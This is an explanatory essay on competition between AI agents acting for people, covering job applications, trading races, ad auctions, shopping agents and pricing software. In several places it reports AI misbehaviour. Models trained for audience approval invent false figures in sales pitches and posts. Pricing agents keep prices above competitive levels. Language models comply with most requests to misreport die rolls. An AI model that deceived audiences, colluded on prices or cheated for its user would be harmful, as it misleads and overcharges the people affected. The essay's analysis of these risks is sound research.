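The increase in deceptive sales pitches is only about three in 1,024 and may be noise. El and Zou averaged three runs of the check, which found deception in 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of pitches before training and in 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after it. The increase on social media is much harder to dismiss, because about 49 posts contained disinformation instead of 17, and the three checks agreed closely. But Llama's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, although it also became more popular with the audience. Qwen's rate nearly tripled but was still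 lower than Llama's had been before training.

The definition of disinformation is also narrow, since GPT-4o looked only for numbers that the source did not contain. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post said 80. The test catches that error, but it would also count a correct number from the model's general knowledge and miss a false claim without numbers. When people checked a sample of 20 texts for each type of harmful content, they mostly agreed with GPT-4o about what met the definitions, but this does not show that the definitions capture deception.

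Another weakness is the simulated audience, which included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the trained models won by similar or larger margins on average, but the side effects were less consistent. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18.0% on average, while average disinformation in elections did not change. Qwen's increase in disinformation on social media with text feedback was 77.4% instead of 188.6%. The models could win elections without inventing more numbers in their statements, so competition doesn't always have to lead to deception.

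In a survey covering 49 products, real people preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is close to the simulated result. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, although only 38 people made them, so it overstates the certainty somewhat. The survey supports the claim that training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that invented details were the reason, and it tested only one model on one task.

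El and Zou also matched their trained models against each other, which is closer to a world where everyone has an agent. On social media, Qwen trained with text feedback won 57.5% of contests against the untrained version but only 53.6% against Qwen trained by the first method, so its advantage fell by about half. In sales, the two trained versions of Llama each beat the untrained model by about six points but were almost even against each other. The advantage can cancel without removing the details that trained models invent. On social media, both trained versions of Qwen were more than twice as likely as the untrained one to include a number that the source did not contain.

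The contest leads to deception as well as wasted effort when a false claim wins as many readers as a true one and is easier to produce. Suppose that Ana and Ben compete for a prize worth 100, and that an invented detail raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56% if the rival is honest. Lying is then worthwhile as long as the expected penalty for getting caught, including fines and lost trust, is below 6. If that penalty is 2, a lone liar can expect 54 and her honest rival 44. If both lie, their chances are even again and each can expect 48, compared with 50 if both had been honest. Readers lose too, because whichever page they choose now contains something false. Each of El and Zou's training runs took only an hour or two on a single graphics processor, so the cost of training would deter hardly anyone. The chance of getting caught matters more, and it may be higher outside the simulation.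 El and Zou note that real audiences can draw on what they already know and punish a fabrication, and a reader whose tap still drips after following a website's advice has good reason not to visit it again.

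## Market position: traders, advertisers and sellers

Suppose Ana and Ben now sell the same kitchen tap from their websites. Each tap costs them $30 and sells for $60, and 100 customers divide evenly between them, so each makes a profit of $1,500. If each spends $500 rewriting product pages to rank higher, the customers still divide evenly and each keeps $1,000. If both cut the price to $50 instead, each also keeps $1,000.

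Ana and Ben lose the same amount either way, but the rewriting uses up $1,000 worth of work and computing, while the price cut leaves $1,000 with the customers. The loss from rewriting is *waste*, because nobody receives what Ana and Ben gave up. The loss from the price cut is a *transfer*, and so is any profit a software company makes on the rewriting.

Both can be prisoner's dilemmas for the sellers. If only Ana cuts her price and all 100 customers come to her, she earns $2,000, so she has a reason to cut it whether or not Ben cuts his. But a price war that leaves every seller worse off is good for buyers, and competition law exists partly to stop sellers from avoiding one.

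### Races between trading programs

The best-measured race between automated agents is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within thousandths or millionths of a second. These programs have narrower tasks than the agents that write job applications, but they also act for people or firms that cannot supervise each decision.

A typical race involves a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade in New York, both of which follow the S&P 500, an index of American shares. When the contract's price rises, somebody's offer to sell shares in the fund at the old price may stay open for a moment. Only the first program to accept that offer gets the almost certain profit. Economists call this kind of trading *latency arbitrage*.

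In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) measured how long opportunities to profit from a gap between two prices lasted. According to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the opportunities' profitability stayed constant. Competition normally reduces an easy profit, but here it reduced only the time available to take it, because the profit depends on how far the two prices have moved apart, not on how quickly the winner reacts.

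In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and the New York area, at a reported cost of $300 million, that cut the round trip for a message from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links were soon faster. Traders' payments to the company were partly a transfer, but building the cable used up labour and materials.

The two-city trade was one of many. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measures others, using records that include failed attempts to trade or to cancel an offer. Ordinary market data show only the successful attempts, so a race looks like any other trade. The records cover all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for FTSE 350 shares over nine weeks in 2015, about 2.2 billion in total.

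Aquilina and colleagues found an average of 537 races a day in each of the 100 largest shares, or about one a minute. The winner most commonly beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived later but won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares, although the average race was worth only about £2. Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses.

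From these figures, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in shares are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. They estimate $7 billion for 2020, when markets were unusually busy. They extrapolate both figures from nine weeks of trading in one city. The estimates exclude currencies, bonds and futures, so the total for all markets could be considerably higher.

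The $5 billion is the size of the prize, not the amount wasted. Contest theory suggests that evenly matched firms could spend nearly all of it on cables, computers and engineers. But six firms win most of the races, and if their advantages last, they probably keep part of the prize as profit. That profit is a transfer from other investors, who pay it even though they don't race. A firm that posts a price risks a faster program trading at that price after it is out of date, so the firm must charge everyone a little more to cover the loss. Aquilina and colleagues estimate this charge at about 53 pence for every £10,000 traded outside the races, and calculate that removing it would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

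### Whether faster trading helps investors

Defenders of high-frequency trading reply that computers have made markets more liquid, meaning that investors can trade quickly without moving the price much. There is good evidence for this. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld (2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automated price quotes in 2003 and found that more algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human to electronic trading reduced costs, but note that most of the fall seems to have come by the mid-2000s.

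Speed can reduce trading costs because a firm takes less risk in making an offer if it can withdraw it quickly once it is outdated. But this works only if the firm is faster than the programs trying to accept the offer. Suppose six equally fast firms see the same news, and one of them has an offer open. The other five try to accept the offer before that firm can withdraw it, and the firm succeeds in withdrawing it one time in six. Making all six faster doesn't change those odds. So even if investors have gained a great deal from automation, they may gain nothing from the latest few microseconds of speed. Budish and colleagues blame the exchanges' rule of processing orders one at a time, and propose frequent batches instead.

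Traders also compete to predict prices, and a prediction is worth less when many others act on it. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) gives a formula for traders choosing between two predictive signals. Suppose one signal is worth 50% more than the other, and each signal's value to a user falls by half if everybody uses it. Then 80% of traders choose the better signal, although their combined earnings would be highest if only 65% did. The difference reduces those earnings by just 2%. This is a model without data, and some of what the traders lose may go to other investors, because prices reflect the information sooner.

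### Advertising auctions

Trading firms pay for their equipment whether or not they win. In an advertising auction, only the winner pays for the slot, but the loser can still end up worse off than if there had been no slot.

Suppose Ana and Ben each earn 50 from selling taps. A search engine then starts selling one advertising slot, which moves 10 from the seller without it to the seller who has it. Before paying for the slot, the winner earns 60 and the loser earns 40, so each will bid up to 20. If both bid 20, the winner is left with 40 after paying, the same as the loser, who pays nothing. Now suppose the search engine instead gives the slot to whichever seller works harder on their page. This is an all-pay auction for a prize worth 20, so they spend 10 each on average.

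| | Ana keeps | Ben keeps | The search engine receives | Used up in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No slot** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Auction where only the winner pays** | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| **Contest where both pay in effort, on average** | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

Ana and Ben should have no preference between the auction and the contest, but the auction is better by 20 for everyone combined. AI agents could still make the auction worse for Ana and Ben. If people bidding for themselves are cautious and stop at 15, the winner keeps 45 and the loser 40. Agents that calculate the slot's full value would bid 20, so another 5 would go from the winner to the search engine.

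The result also depends on where the advertised product's new customers come from. If the slot brings in 10 from people who would not otherwise have bought a tap, and takes nothing from the rival, each seller bids at most 10 and neither loses anything. Real auctions are also partly contests, because sellers spend money on writing advertisements and on bidding software even when they don't win. They do this because search engines commonly charge for each click and consider an advertisement's predicted relevance.

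### What shopping agents buy

An AI agent that shops for a customer judges the contest between sellers. To find out what such agents favor, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* Each page showed eight products of one type, such as toothpaste or fitness watches, in two rows of four. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy one product that would suit a typical person. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to measure the effect of each.

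All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the last two. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving an item from the bottom row to the top helped it about as much as halving its price. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

The agents were also less likely to choose a product labeled "Sponsored". The table assumes a product that starts in the bottom row of the listings with a 10% chance of selection. The last column combines Allouah and colleagues' estimates for the effects of the label and the top row, and ignores the effect on the product that moves down.

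| | With a "Sponsored" label | With the label and a place in the top row |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 8.9% | 25% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 8.0% | 20% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 7.9% | 11% |

Paying for a better position would therefore still work on two of the agents, but would hardly be worth the money with Gemini. If all shopping agents behaved like Gemini, sellers would bid less for slots, and would keep some of the money they now pay platforms or pass it on to buyers through lower prices.

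Whether prices would fall depends on how reliably agents notice lower prices. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 missed it about 9% of the time. Across all the products, raising a price by 1% reduced sales by about 1.6% to 2.2%, which Allouah and colleagues call broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers. These agents would therefore not obviously push prices down more than people do. However, newer models made fewer mistakes than older ones in the simplest tests, and companies have since replaced all three of these models.

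### Sellers who write for shopping agents

Allouah and colleagues also gave one seller at a time an AI agent. The agent received the shop page, the features of the seller's product and every competitor's market share, and rewrote the product description without inventing features. The researchers ran 200 purchases before the rewrite and 200 after, with the products in the same shuffled positions both times.

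The rewrites raised the seller's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most rewrites had no detectable effect, but in a quarter of the combinations of product and model, the gain was statistically significant and sometimes very large. One phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini.

Each shopping agent bought exactly one product, so if all eight sellers rewrote their descriptions, their average gain would have to be zero, as it was for the web pages in C-SEO Bench. Allouah and colleagues did not test this, and acknowledge that adoption by several sellers could make the effects larger or smaller. The experiment also can't show whether customers benefit, because these buyers had no particular needs that a clearer description might have helped them meet.

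A single rewrite costs very little, so the waste would be small if sellers had to tailor their listings to a shopping agent only once. But they may have to start again after an update, even if none of their rivals has done anything. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top, and market shares changed substantially.

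### Who gains when search becomes cheap

Shopping agents could have a larger effect by examining many more sellers than a person would. Hadfield and Koh expect easier search to intensify competition. Ana could charge $60 without worrying about Ben if her customers rarely looked at other websites. But if their agents compare every seller in a second, she and Ben may have to sell at close to cost, which would benefit buyers at the sellers' expense.

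Cheaper search can also benefit sellers by creating sales that would not otherwise have happened. *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (2026) models agents that use a computing token to inspect each product, and sellers who can pay for the tokens. When inspection becomes cheaper, agents inspect more products and more buyers find one that suits them, which benefits buyers and also sellers as a group. When more sellers enter, buyers gain again, but each seller's share of the surplus falls.

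The gains may also be uneven. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) analyses a case in which a platform lists two firms' products. In that case, an AI shopping agent lowers one firm's price and profit, while the other firm's price can rise.

Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, distinguish between making search easier and making it more informative. In their example, an agent could make a customer's search for a caterer easier by saving her a phone call to check a date. It could make the search more informative by finding out that the kitchen can't accommodate a guest's allergy, which she would otherwise have learned at the party. When sellers are alike and can adjust their prices, easier search never makes buyers worse off in this model, but more informative search can.

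Suppose that a suitable caterer is worth 100 to each customer, that exactly one of two caterers suits her, and that catering costs nothing. If she can't tell which one suits her, each is worth 50 to her on average. The caterers look identical to her, so they compete on price until it reaches zero, and she gains 50. Now suppose her agent finds out which caterer suits her. The other is useless to her, so the suitable one can charge almost 100. The total gain has doubled from 50 to 100, but almost all of it goes to the seller. If ten caterers suited her, they would still have to compete on price, and she would keep nearly all of the gain.

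Buyers also depend on what earlier buyers' agents learned. If one agent rejects a caterer over an allergy, and the platform records only that the caterer failed a check, later agents may avoid that caterer even when it would have suited their buyers. Lucier and colleagues show that under such a system, more informative search can reduce how much buyers and their agents learn in the long run. Recording which check the caterer failed can prevent this.

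### Pricing agents that stop competing

Sellers' agents may also escape a price war. Hadfield and Koh report that in repeated pricing games, independent AI agents can learn to keep prices above the competitive level. One proposed explanation is that the agents don't experiment enough to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. There is also some evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, in which case the owners gained at their customers' expense.

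*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) separates the transfer from the waste in such cases. In one of its simulated markets, the sellers' goods are identical and every customer buys at any of the prices involved, so a higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers. In the other, the goods differ and some customers stop buying when prices rise, so both sides lose the benefit of those sales.

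In the second market, agents with a standard set-up from earlier research left buyers with a surplus of 33.7 per period, compared with 71.5 under ordinary competition. By the model's formulas, about 23 of the 38 that buyers lost went to sellers, and about 15 was lost to both sides. The result depended heavily on the information the agents received about the market. With a different set-up, buyers' surplus rose to 66.1 and the loss to both sides almost disappeared. The software's designers may therefore influence prices as much as the sellers who use it.

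### Banks that had to compete

Competition may help firms learn even when it lowers their profits. William Barnett and Morten Hansen (1996) tested this idea in "The Red Queen in Organizational Evolution", using the history of Illinois banks from 1900 to 1993. For most of that period, state law largely confined each bank to one office, so its main rivals were nearby. Barnett and Hansen reasoned that a bank that loses business to a rival looks for ways to improve. If it finds one, it becomes a stronger rival, and the other bank must improve in turn.

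The records mostly fit this account. Banks that had faced more competition recently were less likely to fail and more dangerous to their rivals. Experience of competition in the more distant past made failure more likely, perhaps because banks kept using methods that had suited earlier conditions.

This is useful evidence that Red Queen effects are not always wasteful, although banks were not assigned rivals at random. A bank that survived years of competition may have been well run from the beginning, and statistical controls can only partly rule this out. The benefit also depends on what a firm learns. A bank that gets better at lending can use that skill against any rival, while a seller who learns which column Gemini picks from most often may find that knowledge useless after the next update. Even a bank that has become less likely to fail may earn no more profit than before if its rivals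 have also become stronger.

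## What the agent is asked to want: victory or the principal's welfare

In the contests worked out so far, Ana's agent made more effort only as long as another unit of effort left her better off. If she tells it only to get her the job, it may continue past that point. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from an investment of $100,000. The user hasn't said which methods are acceptable or when the agent should ask before acting. A user who tells an agent only to win a contest also hasn't said how much they are willing to give up to win.

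### Three aims

Ana could give her agent one of three aims:

- **Payoff:** maximise her chance of getting the job times its value, minus the cost of the effort.
- **Victory:** maximise the difference between her payoff and Ben's.
- **Welfare:** do what is best for her overall, which may include advising her not to apply.

When the job is worth 100 to both Ana and Ben and a unit of effort costs 1, two agents that maximise their own principal's payoff spend 25 each, and each principal keeps 25 on average. An agent that wants victory maximises the difference between its principal's payoff and the rival's. It counts the job twice, because Ana gains 100 by getting it and Ben misses out on 100. If x₁ and x₂ are Ana's and Ben's efforts, another unit from Ana adds 200·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² to the difference and costs 1. Two such agents spend 50 each, and since each principal has an even chance of winning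 100, neither keeps anything on average.

The table shows what Ana and Ben keep, with her payoff first.

| | Ben's agent maximises payoff | Ben's agent wants victory |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent maximises payoff** | 25, 25 | 11.1, 22.2 |
| **Ana's agent wants victory** | 22.2, 11.1 | 0, 0 |

Ana keeps more with an agent that maximises her payoff, whichever aim Ben chooses, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Asking her agent to win makes sense only if she cares about finishing ahead of Ben for its own sake.

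An agent that serves Ana's welfare will do better still if it accounts for things the payoff leaves out. Suppose a long commute makes the job worth only 60 to her. An agent that values the job at 100 spends 25 for an even chance of getting it, which leaves her with 5 on average. One that accounts for the commute spends about 14 and leaves her with 8.4. If she could get 10 by doing something else, it would advise her not to apply. A vendor that charges for each application has a reason not to build such an agent. Kolt treats loyalty as one of the central problems with AI agents, and doubts that the usual remedies, such as monitoring and well-designed incentives, will work on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret.

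### Why good advice doesn't end the race

If Ben has an agent, Ana is better off with one too, even after a fee of 5, so an agent that cares only about her welfare must advise her to keep using it. It could truthfully add that she and Ben would both be better off without agents, but she can't bring that about by herself.

Her agent could also hold back in case Ben's does the same. If both spent only 5, each principal would keep 45. But if Ana's agent spends 5 and Ben's still maximises his payoff, Ben's agent spends about 17. Ana's chance falls to 22%, and she keeps about 17 instead of 25, while Ben keeps 60. An agent that gave equal weight to both principals' payoffs might accept this, since the combined payoff rises from 50 to about 78, but it would no longer be serving Ana. If the agents could make a binding agreement, both could hold back without this risk.

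Advice to leave can help the remaining contestants. When three equal contestants compete, each keeps 11.1. If one of them has an alternative worth 15, a welfare-minded agent will advise her to take it, and once she leaves, the other two keep 25 each. But anyone whose alternative is worth less than 11.1 would now gain by entering. If there are many such people, one of them will take her place, and the other two will be back to 11.1 each.

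### Why aggressive agents look good

Suppose that Ana's agent overvalues the job by 20%, treating it as worth 120. It spends 29.8, Ben's agent spends 24.8, and Ana gets the job 54.5% of the time. The mistake lowers her average gain after spending only slightly, from 25 to 24.8, but it lowers Ben's from 25 to 20.7.

Ana loses little because, near the best level of effort, another unit of effort gains her almost exactly as much as it uses up. Ben loses much more because her extra chance of winning comes entirely out of his. In general, if her agent multiplies the value of the job by k and his doesn't, she keeps 100k/(1 + k)² and he keeps 100/(1 + k)². She can never keep more than 25, but she keeps more than Ben whenever k is above 1.

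Here, an aggressive agent therefore leaves Ana with less money than a less aggressive one would, but still with more than her rival. A reviewer who compared the two agents would find that Ana's agent got its user the job more often and left her with more money. The reviewer would notice Ana's loss only by knowing how much she would have kept with a less aggressive agent.

### How selection can favour spite

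Biologists call behaviour *spite* when it harms the individual doing it but harms others more. In 1988 the economist Mark Schaffer showed that evolution can favour spite in a small population, because a behaviour spreads when those who adopt it do better than the rest. In a very large population, the harm to any one rival is too small to matter.

Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, applied this idea to the raffle model. Suppose Ana and Ben both spend 25, and whoever keeps less then copies the other. If Ana tries 30, she keeps 24.5 and Ben keeps 20.5, so Ben copies her. Spending keeps rising this way until both spend 50. At that point, a contestant who cut her spending to 45 would be better off, keeping 2.4 instead of nothing, but she would still keep less than her rival, who would keep 2.6.

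According to *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018), the effort that survives such selection among n contestants is n/(n − 1) times the ordinary equilibrium effort. The table applies this ratio to a prize worth 100.

| Contestants | Each spends in ordinary equilibrium | Each spends after selection | Total spending, before and after |
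|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 25 | 50 | 50, 100 |
| **10** | 9 | 10 | 90, 100 |
| **100** | 0.99 | 1 | 99, 100 |

Selection leads to full dissipation in every row, but with a hundred contestants almost all of the prize's value was already lost without it. Spite therefore matters most in small contests, such as a final round with two candidates. It also does more damage in more decisive contests. If r is 1.5 instead of 1, two contestants spend 75 each on a prize worth 100. Leininger points out in *Is it really overdissipation?* that total spending can't exceed the value of the prize in an ordinary equilibrium where contestants don't randomise.

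Gu and colleagues also consider contestants who must pay to enter and don't know how many rivals they will face, as is common in job applications. Selection then makes people enter at least as often as in ordinary equilibrium, and total spending can exceed the prize even when a small lead counts for little.

None of this requires an agent designed to harm rivals. *On the evolution of prize perceptions in contests* (Boudreau and Shunda, 2010) shows that selection among a limited number of contestants favours those who overvalue the prize, and produces the same behaviour as selecting directly on effort. The surviving agents would treat a job worth 100 as worth 200 if there were two contestants, and as worth 111 if there were ten. By contrast, Sekeris and Luís Santos-Pinto find that when contestants overrate their own effort, more overconfidence lowers effort if overconfidence is already high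 relative to the number of contestants. An agent that overrates its letters may therefore write fewer of them.

People choosing between AI agents could exert similar pressure. A vendor is likely to advertise how often its users get interviews or jobs, because it can't easily measure what they would have kept otherwise. A win rate is an even worse guide than the comparison between Ana and Ben, because it ignores cost. More effort always improves it. Even when each contestant is spending 50 units, an agent that spends 55 wins more often. The only limit is that users may notice they are losing money and give up. El and Zou's training was similar, since it rewarded texts that the audience preferred and did not penalize effort or invented facts.

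That limit may be strong. Sano (2009) argues in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests* that the imitation behind these results is implausible, because it can leave people worse off than if they hadn't competed. Applicants also notice their own bills more easily than their rivals' payoffs. The evolutionary results are therefore better read as a warning about choosing agents by their rankings than as a forecast that spending will use up the full value of every prize.

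### When a different aim gives an advantage

So far, Ben's agent has barely changed its effort in response to the aggressive agent. But in some contests, an aggressive agent can make a rival retreat, so a principal may gain by choosing one. The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling (1960), who argued that a bargainer can benefit by sending someone with different incentives. According to Hadfield and Koh, a common finding since then is that a principal should send an agent who is less desperate to reach agreement.

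Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) studied the incentives that firms give their managers. Suppose two firms produce a good at no cost, and the price is $90 minus $1 for every unit they produce between them. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 30 units and earns $900. If one manager is instead rewarded as if every unit sold earned an extra $18, that firm produces 42 units and earns $1,008, while the other cuts back to 24 units and earns $576. If both owners reward sales this way, each firm produces 36 units and earns $648. The owners therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose what to reward, although buyers gain from the lower price.

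In the contest between Ana and Ben, the same trick fails because they are evenly matched. At equal efforts, a small increase by Ana hardly changes the effort that is best for Ben, so he doesn't cut back. But Avinash Dixit showed in "Strategic Behavior in Contests" (1987) that when one contestant is the favourite, she gains by committing to more effort, and the underdog gains by committing to less.

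Suppose that a unit of effort costs Ana 1 and Ben 2, so that she is the favourite.

| What the agents aim for | Ana keeps | Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Both value the job at 100 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Ana's agent values it at 200 | 48.0 | 4.0 |
| Ben's agent values it at 67 | 56.3 | 12.5 |

Ana, the favorite, gains from having an aggressive agent, at Ben's expense. Ben, the underdog, does best with an agent that undervalues the job. This benefits them both, because Ana's agent can then compete less hard. So restraint can be in an underdog's own interest, but it isn't in a contestant's interest when the two are equals.

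A principal may delegate to make a commitment or because the delegate is more able. "Delegation in Contests" (Kyung Hwan Baik and In-Gyu Kim, 1997) considers both reasons, and the second is the usual reason for buying an AI agent. An agent chosen for its ability helps even if nobody knows about it, but an aim works as a commitment only if the rival knows it and believes that it won't change. Ben normally can't see the instructions that Ana gives her agent, and she could rewrite them in seconds.

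Hadfield and Koh expect AI to make this sort of choice more important, because people can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human agent's. They describe a game in which people choose what their agents want before the agents bargain, and warn that it could become a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from bargaining. Whether the same would happen in a contest depends on its structure. The two producers have a reason to choose aggressive agents, but Ana and Ben, if evenly matched, do not.

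### Lawyers who don't try too hard

Human agents can help the people who hire them by working less hard than those people would like. A lawyer who does all the work on a case but receives only a share of the winnings has less reason to work hard than her client would want. This is *moral hazard*, which arises when someone bears only part of the consequences of a choice that others can't observe. Wärneryd (2000), in *In Defense of Lawyers*, shows that when both parties must have such agents, both can be better off than if they competed themselves.

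Suppose that Ana and Ben are fighting over 100 in court, and each promises a lawyer a third of the money for winning. Each lawyer is competing for 33.3, so in Tullock's model she spends only 8.3 on the case. Ana has an even chance of keeping 66.7, which is worth 33.3 to her. If she and Ben fought the case themselves, they would each spend 25 and keep 25. (A third is also the share that each of them would choose to offer, given what the other offers.)

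Wärneryd's result is about compulsory representation, and the table shows why that matters.

| | Ben has a lawyer | Ben represents himself |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana has a lawyer** | 33.3, 33.3 | 16.7, 56.3 |
| **Ana represents herself** | 56.3, 16.7 | 25, 25 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which hiring a lawyer is the cooperative choice. Whatever Ben does, Ana keeps more by fighting the case herself, because she tries harder than a lawyer would. If the court requires lawyers, neither of them has that temptation.

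An AI agent that maximises Ana's payoff would not hold back as a lawyer does. It bears none of the cost of its effort, so it works as hard as Ana would if she could do the work herself. If both parties replaced their lawyers with such agents, each would keep 25 instead of 33.3, even before paying for the software. If the agents aimed to win instead, neither party would keep anything. This comparison assumes that the lawyers' only fault is laziness and that they are worth their fees. The wage disputes that Ashenfelter and colleagues studied suggest that in practice the lawyers' restraint may save too little to cover those fees.

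Some of this moral hazard could also survive in the way vendors charge. A company that sells unlimited use for a flat monthly fee pays for the computing itself, so it has a reason to do less for each customer, as a lawyer does. CareerBoom's plans also restrain effort by limiting monthly applications. A vendor that charges for every application earns more when its agents send too many, which is the opposite of the moral hazard that Wärneryd describes. Pricing may therefore matter as much as what the user asks the agent to want.

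### What people ask for when they only set a goal

Human agents may also refuse to cheat. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether AI removes that brake too. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, in one of three ways:

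| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Choosing data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Setting a goal between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. In a second, with 801, people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to moral discomfort. People writing a rule must say explicitly that a two should become a six, whereas turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the method to the machine.

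The 15% figure probably understates how honest people were. Only participants who turned the dial all the way to accuracy counted as honest, so anyone who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of these categories.

In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. There was no evidence that they asked the AI to cheat more than the human. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, although they earned money for following instructions. Köbis and colleagues report that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Compliance fell most when the user's instructions included an explicit ban on misreporting, but a ban has to name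 the particular kind of cheating, which is impractical for an agent with many tasks. All four models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

Participants in these experiments had no rivals, and the stakes were a few cents, but the results fit the earlier example in which an invented detail raises Ana's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Suppose she weighs that gain of 6 against 2 for the risk of getting caught and 5 for guilt. The total of 7 exceeds the gain, so she stays honest. If telling an agent to win reduces her guilt to 1, the total falls to 3 and lying becomes worthwhile, though she may never find out that the agent lied.

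Automated judges could make the problem worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites research by Alain Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with a person. But delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. The same paper reports that it encouraged cooperation in a game where group members must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people treated others about as generously when a language model had been chosen to decide as when it took over at random. These games reward contributions or fairness, whereas a rank-ordered contest rewards getting ahead, so Köbis and colleagues' experiment is probably a better guide to what contestants would do.

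### Language models in contests

Direct evidence on how language models compete is scarce. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reviews 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. The models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical equilibrium than people. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. Teo found no published comparison for Tullock contests or all-pay auctions.

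Teo expects language models to play the textbook solutions to well-known games, because those solutions are in their training data. If so, an AI agent might compete less hard than its principal would. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment by Roman Sheremeta in which impulsiveness was the main reason people overspent. If Ana and Ben each impulsively spent 35, they would keep 15 each, and agents that stopped at 25 would leave both better off. This is a good argument for delegation as long as nobody tells the agents to win.

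*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows how much the instructions matter. Agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid for a resource, and each received a share equal to its share of the bids. The payoff formula is the same as in Tullock's contest, although the agents divide the resource instead of competing for a chance to win all of it. When the prompt told each agent to maximise its payoff in the current round only, they settled at the ordinary equilibrium. If the resource were worth 100, two equal agents at that equilibrium would each bid 25 and receive 50, for a net gain of 25.

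Under another prompt, the agents' goal was to maximise their total payoff over ten rounds. The prompt also included an explanation that everyone gains if all bids fall by the same factor, and advice to match low bids and punish high ones. This time the agents cut their bids sharply. In one round, on the same scale, one agent bid 5 and the other 10, which left the first with about 28 and the second with about 57. The first agent kept its bid low, reasoning that it was still better off than before and that the other might match it. If both bid 5, each would keep 45.

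The agents cooperated without a binding agreement, but their prompt included near-explicit instructions for doing so, and they had several rounds in which to reward and punish each other. Yao and colleagues found that larger groups cooperated when each agent could see the others' bids, but not when it could see only the total. Job applicants usually compete against any given rival only once and don't know how much effort the others have made. A prompt that worked for two agents over ten rounds would therefore probably do little to make the agents of 500 applicants cooperate.

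When contestants lose nothing by trying harder, a contest tests only their ability to win. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of a game in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Every entry played every other, and entries were ranked by matches won. Unused trips were worth nothing, so candidates had no reason to save any.

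More than 200 people took part, and when Dagaev and colleagues added one entry from each of several popular language models, people still took the top ten places. The best entry made at least 13 trips to each of five states and only three to five to each of the others, which is sensible when five states are enough to win. The models tended to submit simpler, more predictable allocations. This was in late 2025, and newer models may do better, but it shows that an agent told only to win won't necessarily find a good strategy.

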